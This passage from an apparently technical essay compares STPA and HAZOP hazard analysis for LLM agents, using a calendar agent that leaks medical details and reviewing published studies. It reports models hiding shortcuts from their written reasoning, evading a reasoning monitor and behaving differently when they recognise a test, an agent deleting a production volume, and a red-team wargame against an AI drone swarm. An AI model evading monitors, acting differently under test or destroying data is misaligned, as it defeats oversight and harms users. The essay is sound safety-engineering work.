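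Even before the penalty had its effect, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for suggesting a cause than for ruling one out. If the calendar agent writes "colleagues can see this appointment anyway", the analyst has a strong lead to test, but if it writes nothing about privacy, the analyst learns little. The analyst would also need to know whether the provider had ever penalised the reasoning in training, which customers of most providers cannot find out.

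The difficulty of the task also matters. *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Google's safety report, describes the model's reasoning as readable by default. It reports that the model can often evade a monitor that reads this reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. Monitoring therefore offers some protection when an agent plans a complicated software change. But telling Bob about a new time is easy, and a model could include medical details in the message without writing any reasoning.

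### What opacity costs each method

HAZOP works almost as well when the model cannot be inspected, because the team records the extra words in the email as a deviation whatever led the model to add them. However, HAZOP does not prompt the team to consider the model's beliefs. A member may still mention one, as in the earlier row where no confirmation arrives and the model assumes that the move failed. That belief is recorded as part of the consequences, and the team could have completed the form correctly without it.

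STPA requires the analyst to ask what the controller took to be true, which can reveal that the calendar agent has no information about who can see an event. However, the answer looks like a finding even when nobody can verify it. "The model believes that Bob can see the appointment" has the same form as "the computer's process model was 'on the ground'", but an engineer can verify only the second. Thomas expects analysts to take such questions to experts on the system, but for a language model there may be no expert who knows the answer.

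Barrett and colleagues note that STPA has long dealt with people, who, like AI models, are "grown" and hard to see into. Conjecture in the fourth step is therefore nothing new. But analysts know a good deal about how pilots misread displays, and pilots tend to make similar mistakes. Analysts have had much less time to learn how language models go wrong, and the next version may go wrong differently. Barrett and colleagues also accept that speed and the scale of possible deception may set AI apart.

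Thomas's procedure offers a better defence against speculation about the model's beliefs. The analyst starts with broad scenarios, looks for a solution to each, and adds detail only after failing to find one. For example, the analyst can write "`list_events` correctly shows that the appointment is private, and the model reveals it anyway", and then ask what would prevent the harm. If the scaffold can keep the appointment out of the context when the model writes to Bob, the analyst doesn't need to decide what the model was thinking. Only the scenarios that remain unsolved require conjecture about the model's beliefs, which the analyst can treat as a hypothesis to test.

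### Feedback, altered inputs and outside constraints

Three kinds of safeguard remain useful when nobody can say why the model acts as it does.

Better feedback is the easiest remedy to implement. The scaffold should supply any fact that a safe decision depends on, shortly before the decision and in a form that is hard to misread. For the calendar agent, this means returning each event's visibility, the time of the last update and the source of any note from memory. This helps only if the model uses the information, and the AISI result shows that a designer can't assume it will.

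A developer can test that by altering the feedback. To investigate the medical leak, the developer could keep the user's request fixed and run the agent with two versions of the `list_events` result, one that omits the appointment's visibility and one that states that only the user can see it. If the leak disappears in the second version, missing information was probably the cause, and supplying it is the remedy. If the leak continues, the developer should restrict what the model can see or send rather than add more information. Similar tests can delay a result, remove it or make it contradict an earlier one.

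Because a model's output varies, each version needs many runs. If the model leaks with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs are compatible with a leak rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that resolves a thousand such conflicts a week could leak about ten times. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon does this much more often than its predecessor.

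Constraints outside the model do not depend on its beliefs. Crane argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the systems that receive its commands. He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that the agent can't complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. The equivalent for the calendar agent would be an email account that can write only to attendees and holds each message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. A delay helps only if somebody looks in time. A 48-hour delay would probably have been enough for Crane, who noticed the deletion at once, but a user in a meeting may not see a message within ten minutes.

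Limiting an agent to a few tools narrows what can go wrong, but the developer still has to constrain how the agent uses each one. The calendar agent has only three predefined tools, and it leaked medical details by using one of them as designed. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that Railway's predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue".

An outside check also has a process model. Software that blocks deletions in production needs a list of production volumes, and if that list is wrong, the check will fail just as the agent did. But an engineer can open and correct the list, unlike the agent's process model.

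## Published STPA analyses of LLM agents

Researchers have published several STPAs of systems built on LLMs since early 2024. Only some of the systems are agents, and only some of the analyses cover all four STPA steps. The analyses also differ in where they place the LLM in the control structure.

### Controller, controlled process or both

In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) analysed a question-answering system for military planners, whose orders can run to more than 100 pages. An embedding model turns text into numbers so that software can match passages by meaning, a retrieval program fetches the relevant passages, and an LLM writes the answer. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is a wrong answer. Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions: three for the embedding model,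 four for the retrieval program, four for the LLM, and six for the whole system, its interfaces and the person overseeing it.

Many of these entries could have come from a HAZOP. "LLM does not provide response" and "Retrieval agent provides records too late" apply the guide words "no" and "late" to data passing between components, and hardly any of the 17 entries gives a context. An LLM that only answers questions doesn't command anything, so the analyst has little to examine except its output, whereas an agent that calls tools has control actions in the proper sense.

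Schulker used the list to judge existing LLM metrics. Some types were irrelevant to the losses, and the LLM literature was no help with security risks such as the model revealing information it should not share.

The app in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* is closer to an agent. It recommends hiking trails, and its LLM calls an outside service for trail data when a user asks for, for example, dog-friendly routes near a town. But the analysts applied their six-item checklist to the actions of data scientists, who upgrade or downgrade the LLM or change its prompts, so the LLM is the controlled process. The results cover how a team might mismanage the model, not when one of the model's own calls would be unsafe.

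In the coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues analysed, the LLM is both a controller and a controlled process. The control structure has three controllers, from top to bottom: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent acts on commands from people and changes the company's code, which is the main controlled process. The calendar agent has the same arrangement on a smaller scale.

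A system can also change roles without any change to its software. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, studied a program that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program constrains them and becomes a controller. The calendar agent would also become a controller if a company told its staff to accept whatever times the agent proposed.

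*Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats an LLM that drafts hazard analyses as one of five controllers. Doshi and colleagues restrict a calendar agent's tool calls, which implies that the model is a controller, but they publish no control structure.

| System | Role of the AI | Reaches loss scenarios? | Did an LLM draft entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering for military planners | Listed as a controller, but only supplies answers | No | Not reported |
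| Sepsis warnings, insulin doses and image generation | Varies with the system and how people use it | Yes | Not reported |
| Trail app | Controlled process | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar agent | Controller, by implication | No | Not reported |
| Coding agent | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Hazard-analysis tool | One of five controllers | No | Yes |

In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to find risks in how LLM tools behave and how engineers work with them. They proposed validation and training, but the effectiveness of these measures still needs testing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* analysed a research agent working inside an AI company and found human, organisational and technical causes of harm.

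### Many losses from a simple app

Traditional STPAs concentrate on severe losses such as deaths. The trail app's analysts wanted to cover everything that might matter to anyone the app affects, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The analysts then merged similar hazards, which left 50.

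They designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards: weak personalisation, the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, and the lack of any way for users to withdraw consent. They did not design one for a hazard they single out as one they would not have anticipated, that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. The LLM made hazards easy to find, but people still had to choose which ones to pursue, and the method gave them little help with that.

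The hazard "The system lacks a dashboard" is also flawed, because it describes a missing safeguard rather than a hazardous state. This wording sets the remedy in advance, and the analysts then added a dashboard.

The later steps of STPA did improve that remedy. When the analysts examined the new monitoring, they noticed that nothing made an operator look at the dashboard regularly or keep paying attention after a run of false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for finding and eliminating false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

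Their entries for the LLM itself are weaker. In one, premature actions, "like upgrading the model without thorough analysis or confirmation", can destabilise operations, but the entry doesn't specify which upgrade is dangerous or what the analysis should cover. The matching loss scenario is more useful. In it, data scientists trust a new version's general improvements without checking how it works with the trail service. A developer could turn that into a test to run before each upgrade.

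### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani and colleagues studied how much of STPA has to change for AI. Besides the sepsis program, which uses a simple statistical model, they analysed a system that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes and image generators that artists use for storyboards. From these cases they wrote a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps all four steps of STPA but adapts them to three difficulties.

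Developers choose a model's data and design but have little control over what it learns. Rismani and colleagues therefore draw the system's boundaries around activities that people do control, such as collecting data, developing the model and using its output. They drew three boundaries for each of three systems and made a control diagram for each of the nine boundaries. Like DeepSTPA, this approach extends the analysis back into training, but it doesn't require analysing the layers of a neural network.

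PHASE adds loss scenarios for uncertain capability, in which a model's abilities change faster than its safeguards. These changes can happen when developers retrain or update the model, or when people find new uses for it. Rismani and colleagues call this type of scenario unique to AI, but that goes too far, because the safety tests at Moerdijk also failed to keep up with a change in the catalyst. AI probably differs in that such changes happen more often and a company renting a model may not control their timing.

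An image generator can produce almost anything, so a system boundary around "use of the generator" is too vague to show which hazards anyone can control. Rismani and colleagues narrow the boundary to making and publishing one particular output, such as a storyboard. The artist's prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish then become places to intervene. An analyst could similarly narrow the boundary for a general-purpose agent by analysing "move a meeting and tell the attendees" separately from its other tasks.

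PHASE also considers a broader range of losses. For the image generators, these include lost creativity and diversity, and for the insulin system, lost comfort and autonomy as well as injury. The step for finding unsafe control actions needed little modification, although whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on its exact timing. For example, an alarm from the sepsis program has different effects on a doctor who understands it and one who doesn't.

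None of the three systems is an LLM agent. The insulin system comes closest because it acts without a person approving each dose. Rismani and colleagues treat such a learning system's map of its environment as its process model and its reward model as its control algorithm. An LLM agent isn't divided this way, so PHASE is more useful for deciding what to put around the model than for explaining the model's choices.

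### From requirements to enforceable rules

Doshi and colleagues used STPA mainly to decide what the calendar agent must do. They derived losses from the values of the agent's stakeholders, identified behaviour that could cause each loss, judged which losses were worth addressing, and wrote two requirements. Software can't check a requirement written in ordinary English, so they rewrote each as a formal specification.

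| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| A notification contains only essential details of the event, and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to anyone who isn't attending, and an email must exclude anything private to its recipient |
| After updating an event, the agent promptly notifies all the other attendees | Each update leads directly to one email to every attendee |

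The privacy specification is easier to check than the requirement because a calendar records who is attending, but the specification omits part of the requirement. Suppose the user types "I'm at the hospital at noon, so please move Bob" and never adds the visit to the calendar. The requirement forbids the agent from telling Bob about the hospital. The specification protects only event details, so it would allow the agent to tell him unless someone had also labelled the user's messages as private.

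To enforce the specifications, Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule:

- A **blocklist** refuses certain flows, such as private data going into an email.
- A **mustlist** requires certain actions, such as emailing each attendee after an update.
- An **allowlist** lets safe actions proceed without asking, such as the first email to each attendee after an update.
- A **confirmation** rule asks the user about doubtful cases, such as whether to include a private detail.

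The rules depend on knowing what each tool does and how sensitive its data is. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling them. MCP includes only a few optional hints about a tool's behaviour, which developers are advised not to trust. Doshi and colleagues would require three labels for what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a confirmation instead of a refusal.

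A company can vouch for the labels on tools it wrote. For outside tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only those from trusted suppliers or requiring someone to certify the labels before use.

They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their description covers the agent's steps, its tools, and the labelled messages between them. An unsafe outcome is a true-or-false condition, such as "private data has reached an unauthorised tool". Alloy then searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one that makes the condition true. This suits an opaque controller because nobody has to predict which sequence the LLM will choose.

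The guarantee does not cover leaks that need more steps than the search allows, or leaks caused by a wrong label. Alloy also checked a description of the system, not a working agent. When the paper appeared in April 2026, the software to intercept real tool calls was still only planned, as were tests of how many risky combinations the process covers and how often users would tire of confirmations.

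Doshi and colleagues published no table of unsafe control actions and no loss scenarios, so most of their analysis corresponds to the first step of STPA. The third step might have exposed the conflict between emailing immediately after an update and rereading the calendar first. Their work is stronger evidence that developers can enforce a safety rule than that STPA finds the right rules.

### A stop command that comes too late

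Carlucci and colleagues carried out more of the STPA steps. They defined six losses and concentrated on two: the loss of proprietary information, and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. They then listed eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the model can actually do and an agent that works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene.

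They wrote three constraints for each hazard, 24 in total: one on what must not happen, one on how the system should respond if it happens anyway, and one on how to recover after a loss. The calendar agent's constraints in the earlier tables cover only prevention. A recovery constraint might require the agent to keep a record of every change, so the user can restore the calendar.

Carlucci and colleagues highlight two reasons the oversight team might stop the agent too late. The team may see that it should stop the agent but lose time on the company's decision procedure, or the warning may arrive late. Neither case involves a component failure in the usual sense, and an engineer could look for both without knowing why the model produced the output.

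The timing can be written as a simple condition. Let *d* be the time people need to detect a problem, *p* the time to decide on a response, *s* the time for the stop command to take effect, and *h* the time before the harm is irreversible. A stop command can prevent the harm only if:

*d* + *p* + *s* < *h*

The whole PocketOS incident took nine seconds, so no realistic human procedure could have met this condition, and faster detection would have made little difference. Railway's new 48-hour delay instead raises *h*, on the other side of the inequality. One of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints similarly requires the system to slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight catches up.

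The loss scenarios follow Thomas's four locations for a fault and fall into 35 general types. Ten concern the controller, nine the feedback, seven the carrying out of the action and nine the controlled process. The model's opacity affects some of the controlled-process types as well as the controller types. When a person is the controller, the agent is the controlled process, and some of those nine types concern how it reacts to a command.

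Five of the ten controller types apply to the agent's own actions, and several have names from human psychology. "Expertise gap", for example, explains both an engineer who fails to correct the agent and an agent that fails to write the requested code. An analyst can check this explanation for the engineer but can only guess that it applies to the agent.

### Language models as analysts

Carlucci and colleagues used an LLM to draft many of these scenarios. It generated about 250, covering all four locations for every unsafe control action. These were too specific to be useful for such a simple control structure, so a separate instance of the LLM grouped them into the general types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the LLM may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and advise readers to treat the listed scenarios as candidates.

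In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, four models analysed the same system under the same instructions and produced between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions each. Software sets out the cells to fill, but each model first identifies the controllers and actions itself, so a model that draws a more detailed control structure has more cells. The length of the list may therefore depend more on the model than on the system's dangers.

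Comparing two lists is also difficult. The tool originally matched entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words solved part of the problem, and matching by meaning raised the match rate by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. Anyone comparing the hazards found by two analyses could likewise count a hazard as missed when it was only worded differently.

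None of these studies reports what share of its LLM-written entries independent experts would accept. In the trial of LLM-run HAZOPs, most scenarios were invalid. A larger share of STPA entries may be valid, since a fixed table gives the model more structure, but nobody has shown this for an LLM agent.

### An analysis tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* aims mainly to apply STPA to the tool itself. The five controllers include a program that compares answers from different models and a gate that can block the export of a report. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

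The analysts turned these hazards into eight governance rules, such as logging every model call and recording which model version produced each result. Ordinary code enforces these rules. Another 21 rules govern what the model writes. For example, it must consider all four types of unsafe control action, must not invent safety standards, and must give every constraint a testable condition.

To check the rules, the analysts ran the tool on a description of itself and used a keyword search to see which rules reappeared in its output. Two strong models together produced all eight governance rules and 18 of the other 21. Two weaker models produced three of the governance rules and 12 of the others. The analysts conclude that a capable model can derive the rules from the tool's design.

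This test is less convincing because the models' instructions already contained all 29 rules. A better test is the run without any rules, where the weaker pair still produced six of the eight governance rules, more than with the full set, and averaged 4.7 over three runs. This suggests that the hazards do follow from the design, but it also shows that the score is a poor measure of the rules' value. Longer descriptions also inflate the score, which rose from three to eight when the analysts expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding components.

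Two comparisons support the analysts' broader claim that these hazards are typical of AI-assisted tools. Analyses of a car's brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system under the full set of rules produced none of the eight hazards from the main comparison. An analysis of a code-review assistant designed by different people produced all eight, though the instructions again included the rules.

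The analysts also wrote 20 prompts to provoke bad work, such as invented citations or skipped types of unsafe control action, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 with no rules and 1.85 with the 21 writing rules. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect, averaging 1.05. Adding the eight governance rules did not improve the scores, but the prompts did not test the logging and export controls that those rules cover.

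Specific instructions about STPA therefore seem to make a model's drafts more disciplined, but the experiment did not measure whether these instructions help the model find more real hazards. No safety engineers scored the same analyses independently, and the analysts' judgement of what counts as safe shaped both the scoring and the keyword search.

### Data, experts and second methods

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they reconstructed a typical AI company from published safety frameworks, risk reports and regulations. They describe their findings as illustrative. They chose not to rank the hazards, because they had no incident records to estimate how likely or severe each one was. A developer with such records could apply the same method to its real control structure instead of the assumed one.

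Rismani and colleagues had better access to the people behind their systems. For the insulin system, they met monthly for eight months with two researchers, one of whom was developing its algorithms. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. They then compared the hazards with published research, asked experts to review them, and revised the guideline's wording after a trial with graduate students. This is the most thorough outside check in the group, but the systems are not LLM agents.

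Using a second method alongside STPA is less common. Doshi and colleagues used Alloy to test their rules, but it could not reveal any loss they had forgotten to list. Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) examines documents that describe how a system should work and looks for missing responsibilities or feedback. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even if nothing fails.

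STECA found responsibilities that published documents do not assign to anyone, STPA found interventions that come too late, and FRAM found ways sound safeguards could weaken over time. STECA and STPA needed little adaptation. To apply FRAM to the agent, Carlucci and colleagues had to drop its usual assumption that technology behaves consistently. The three methods target different problems, so these results support combining them but do not show which finds more. The Software Engineering Institute's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026) similarly pairs a security version of STPA with a wargame.

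Another possible check is to have different people repeat the analysis. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. Neither study had a second team analyse the same system independently, so it is unknown how much either result depends on the analysts.

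## Evidence on what each method finds and misses

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every evaluation against older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older method found and many others, and used fewer resources. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, note that the handbook gives no references for this. Other researchers' published comparisons are mostly small, few report counts, and none applies both STPA and HAZOP to an LLM agent.

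### STPA and HAZOP on the same system

Heikkilä and colleagues at the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland applied both methods to a planned fleet of driverless carriers that move containers around a port. The carriers share roads with trucks, manually driven machines, pedestrians, and cyclists. One computer system runs the port's logistics, another sends each carrier the next part of its route, and a third controls access to the area.

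Three researchers carried out the STPA and two carried out the HAZOP. All five had several years' experience with traditional methods, and one member of the STPA team had used STPA before. The teams first agreed on a single description of the system, so they shared some ideas. They then worked separately and took about the same amount of time.

The STPA and HAZOP teams found mostly similar scenarios. Many hazards of autonomous driving result from commands that arrive late or in the wrong order, and both methods prompt analysts to consider these errors. The HAZOP team could add guide words for autonomy but found none worth adding.

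Heikkilä and colleagues report that STPA helped with cases in which the system works as designed and still causes harm, and with the question of whether a carrier had executed a command. It also made the analysts state the context of every scenario. They also report that HAZOP picks up any deviation, including many with no serious consequences, while STPA's first step limits the analysis to losses that matter to stakeholders.

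These differences are less informative than they look. The researchers judged the methods by the participants' experience, without counting scenarios, and they name no scenario that only one team found. Anyone who knew how the two methods are defined could have predicted the differences without a trial. The overlap is more surprising, because it suggests that competent analysts find much the same hazards with either method, at least when the hazards concern timing.

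In the trial, STPA also required a much deeper understanding of the method, and its long written entries sometimes got in the way of group work. The team found it hard to tell whether the control structure was complete. It also found less guidance for writing loss scenarios than for the earlier steps, and thought industry checklists would help. The limited guidance is a problem for LLM agents because the model's opacity causes the most trouble in the loss scenarios.

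Heikkilä and colleagues conclude that STPA complements HAZOP and might even replace it, but that nobody can yet say which. Sultana, Okoh and colleagues (2019), in *Hazard analysis*, examined whether STPA could replace HAZOP, using ship-to-ship transfer of liquefied natural gas. They had expected HAZOP to struggle with a process with many interacting controllers, but they too concluded that STPA complements HAZOP. They warn that this conclusion rests on one case.

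In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun and Li (2021) evaluated the four methods for a car's automatic emergency brakes, using a model from research on why people adopt new technology. The model is a reasonable way to find out which method engineers would be willing to use, but it doesn't measure which one finds more hazards. Sun and Li also discuss the advantages of each method and the possibility of combining the methods.

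Other comparisons favour STPA more strongly. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* (Gomola and Utne, 2024) cites two studies of autonomous ships that both rated STPA best at covering the most important hazards. In a third study, of an underwater vehicle, the analysts based a quantitative risk model on STPA and kept HAZOP as a useful supplement. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the nuclear industry, reports that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had ignored. Teikari also wanted to see more experience from independent users, which would still be useful.

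### A controlled experiment without HAZOP

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) counted what analysts found using STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They did not include HAZOP. In fault tree analysis, analysts start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In FMEA, they consider how each component could fail and what would follow.

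The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software. Each group merged its requirements into one list.

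Abdulkhaleq and Wagner defined recall as the number of requirements found with one method divided by the number found with all three methods together. Coverage is the same fraction, but it counts types of requirement instead of individual requirements. Examples of types are requirements dealing with a missing input and those dealing with a wrong output.

| Mean result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
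|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Coverage of types | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both FMEA (*p* = 0.021) and fault trees (*p* = 0.001) but took longer than either, and all of these differences were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

The three methods' recall figures add up to exactly 100 per cent. The sum would be higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. Either no two groups wrote the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, "recall" is each method's share of everything the students wrote, and STPA's 44 per cent doesn't show how much of its output the other methods missed, or what all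 three missed.

Coverage measures variety better, but the list of types came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may favour STPA, the method she created. The comparison also uses only nine group lists, three for each method.

Students using STPA worked longer than those using FMEA or fault trees, but they wrote requirements at least as fast. Recall divided by time was about 0.38 percentage points a minute for STPA, 0.35 for FMEA and 0.26 for fault trees. The paper calls STPA less efficient because it took longer in total.

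These FMEA results can't be assumed to apply to HAZOP. Both methods go through a system part by part, but FMEA looks for broken components, while HAZOP looks at what passes between them. An FMEA of the calendar agent would reveal little about an extra sentence in an email from a model that is working normally. The case study in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) also doesn't include HAZOP.

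### A wargame with an AI agent

The closest thing to a test on an LLM agent comes from the Software Engineering Institute. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, March 2026) describes an exercise on a drone swarm that guards a base's perimeter. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, which turns the person's intentions into missions, while a vision model reports what the drones see.

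The defending team used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA that also looks for deliberate attacks that could cause an unsafe control action. The attacking team used a modified form of the same method. The attacking team did not know the details of the design, so it identified the functions any such system would need, such as planning a mission and avoiding obstacles, and looked for ways to make them fail.

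Both teams listed the same four losses, though the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards mostly matched too, but the defenders missed one that the attackers listed, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

The attackers then devised 21 attacks:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the defenders' system? | 20 yes, 1 no |
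| Had the defenders anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Did it succeed? | 3 fully, 7 partly, 11 no |

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and choose protections. The counts support this, but specialists who applied the method still failed to foresee 11 of the attacks, just over half. Both results can hold because a protection that removes a design weakness can stop attacks nobody foresaw. The published totals don't show how many of the 11 unforeseen attacks were among the 10 that succeeded, so we can't tell how much the lack of foresight weakened the defense.

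The missed hazard is perhaps more worrying than any single attack, because a hazard left off the list is also missing from every later STPA table.

This was one small exercise on one system. The success rates also appear to be at least partly judgements, since the recorded outcome for one attack is that someone would have to test it in practice. Both teams thought in terms of control, so both could have missed an attack that STPA makes hard to see. No team used HAZOP, so the exercise gives no evidence on whether that method would have found other gaps or fewer. A HAZOP team might, for example, have treated the vision model's reports and the agent's mission commands as nodes.

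One result does apply to agents built on rented models. The attackers identified five functions without seeing the design, and all five were in it. Analysts can therefore make considerable progress on an STPA while knowing little about the system's internals.

### How much analysts differ

Comparisons of two methods also depend on the analysts who use them. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would have produced different results for their coding agent. A few studies have measured such differences, which are large enough to obscure a modest advantage of one method over another.

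The best figures on HAZOP come from a British defence project. Two contractors competing to supply the same equipment for a land vehicle each had to identify the equipment's hazards. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from earlier projects, and the hours they recorded on the main related tasks differed by less than 2 per cent. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes how two independent safety auditors each compared the contractors' hazard lists.

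| Number of hazards | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 46 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 40 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including any that both missed | 84 | 47 |

The last row uses a technique that biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some, tag them, release them and catch a second batch. The share of the second batch with tags indicates what fraction of the population they caught the first time. If two teams find *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards, and *N*₁₂ are on both lists, the estimated total is:

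*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

At the midpoint this gives an estimate of 46 × 40 / 22, or about 84 hazards, which suggests that about 20 were on neither list. By the end the estimate had fallen to 47, only one more than the teams had found in total.

The estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Two teams that both spot the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones will have very similar lists, so the formula will give a low estimate of how many hazards are missing. Some of the improvement may reflect the second auditor's judgement of what counts as a match. For example, one contractor had written "human error" where the other had listed a stressful environment, poor training and poor manuals. Some differences were real, because the two designs differed.

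One contractor left out excessive vibration and the other left out inadequate ventilation, both ordinary hazards. The teams gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards, and for two of the others, one team chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences in design explained most of the serious disagreements, such as one contractor's use of a more toxic material.

Caseley and colleagues also report experiments by Suokas (1985) that checked HAZOP against real accidents. HAZOP found 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. It found 89 per cent of the hazards that the experimenters knew about and that HAZOP is meant to find. Analysts agreed completely in only one of three studies, and agreement fell as low as 50 per cent when Suokas also counted the deviations and standing conditions behind the hazards. In one case, the most experienced analyst found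 the fewest hazards.

STPA has no comparable record against accidents, but Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested it alongside two other systems-based methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022). They measured whether the same analyst got the same results on a second attempt and how well the results matched a reference set of risks. STPA identified the most risks, but this does not show that it was more accurate, because its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate and the three methods did not differ significantly.

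Pooling several analysts' results seems to help. Dallat and Salmon studied Net-HARMS, one of the other methods in that test, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly against the experts' reference, but their combined results were significantly better. If one HAZOP team finds 71 per cent of the hazards, two such teams that miss hazards independently would together find 1 − 0.29², or about 92 per cent. Real teams miss many of the same hazards, so the gain would be smaller.

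Software does not remove this variation, as the very different lists that language models produced for *Who Analyses the Analyser?* show.

### Why a full table can still miss hazards

That tool's tables are described as complete "by construction" because the model must fill every cell with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. The claim covers the tables' structure, not their content, and one of the tool's rules calls for a disclaimer that the analysis may be incomplete.

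Prompt coverage is the share of the method's prompts that the analyst considered. It is easy to confuse with hazard coverage, which is the share of real hazards that the analyst found. For the calendar agent, STPA generates 12 prompts and HAZOP generates at least 77, and anyone can check whether the analyst has considered them all. Nobody knows the total number of real hazards, so hazard coverage can't be calculated.

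An analyst can therefore reach 100 per cent prompt coverage and still have almost any level of hazard coverage. A cell with five possible unsafe control actions counts as full even if the analyst records only one. Suppose the agent promises Bob that the user will write Bob's report if he agrees to move the meeting. H-1 to H-3 don't cover promises, so the analyst could fill all twelve cells correctly without recording this one.

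HAZOP can miss hazards in the same way. If the email tool can attach files but nobody has listed attachments as a property, the team won't ask whether the agent might attach the wrong file.

Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types of unsafe control action are complete, but the types cover the ways an action can be unsafe, not the circumstances in which it is unsafe. For example, "provides `send_email`" falls under one type but can occur in an unlimited number of contexts, so an analyst who considers all four types can still miss an unsafe one.

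Full tables are still useful because they stop an analyst from skipping the dull cells and let a reviewer see at once what the analyst judged harmless. But they aren't evidence that little remains to be found. Comparing independent lists, as the British auditors did, gives at least some indication of how much remains.

### A fair test for LLM agents

A fair test would need several teams per method, all analysing the same agent. With only one team per method, any difference in results could come from the people rather than the method. The teams should receive an identical description of the tools, instructions, scaffold and model version, have equal time, and include someone experienced in the method they are using. Further teams given the same time but no method would show whether either method improves on ordinary brainstorming.

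Each team would hand in its findings before the agent went into use. Someone would then have to rewrite the findings in a common style, because STPA's five-part sentences are easy to recognise and the assessors should not know which method a team had used. The assessors would match the findings, following rules fixed in advance for cases like "human error".

Each method's score would be the share of later incidents that its list had included. This is the measure behind Suokas's 71 per cent figure, applied to both methods on the same system. Listed hazards that have not yet occurred should not count as mistakes, because a rare hazard may still occur later. When Dallat and Salmon had experts review their participants' supposed false alarms, the experts thought these might be credible risks.

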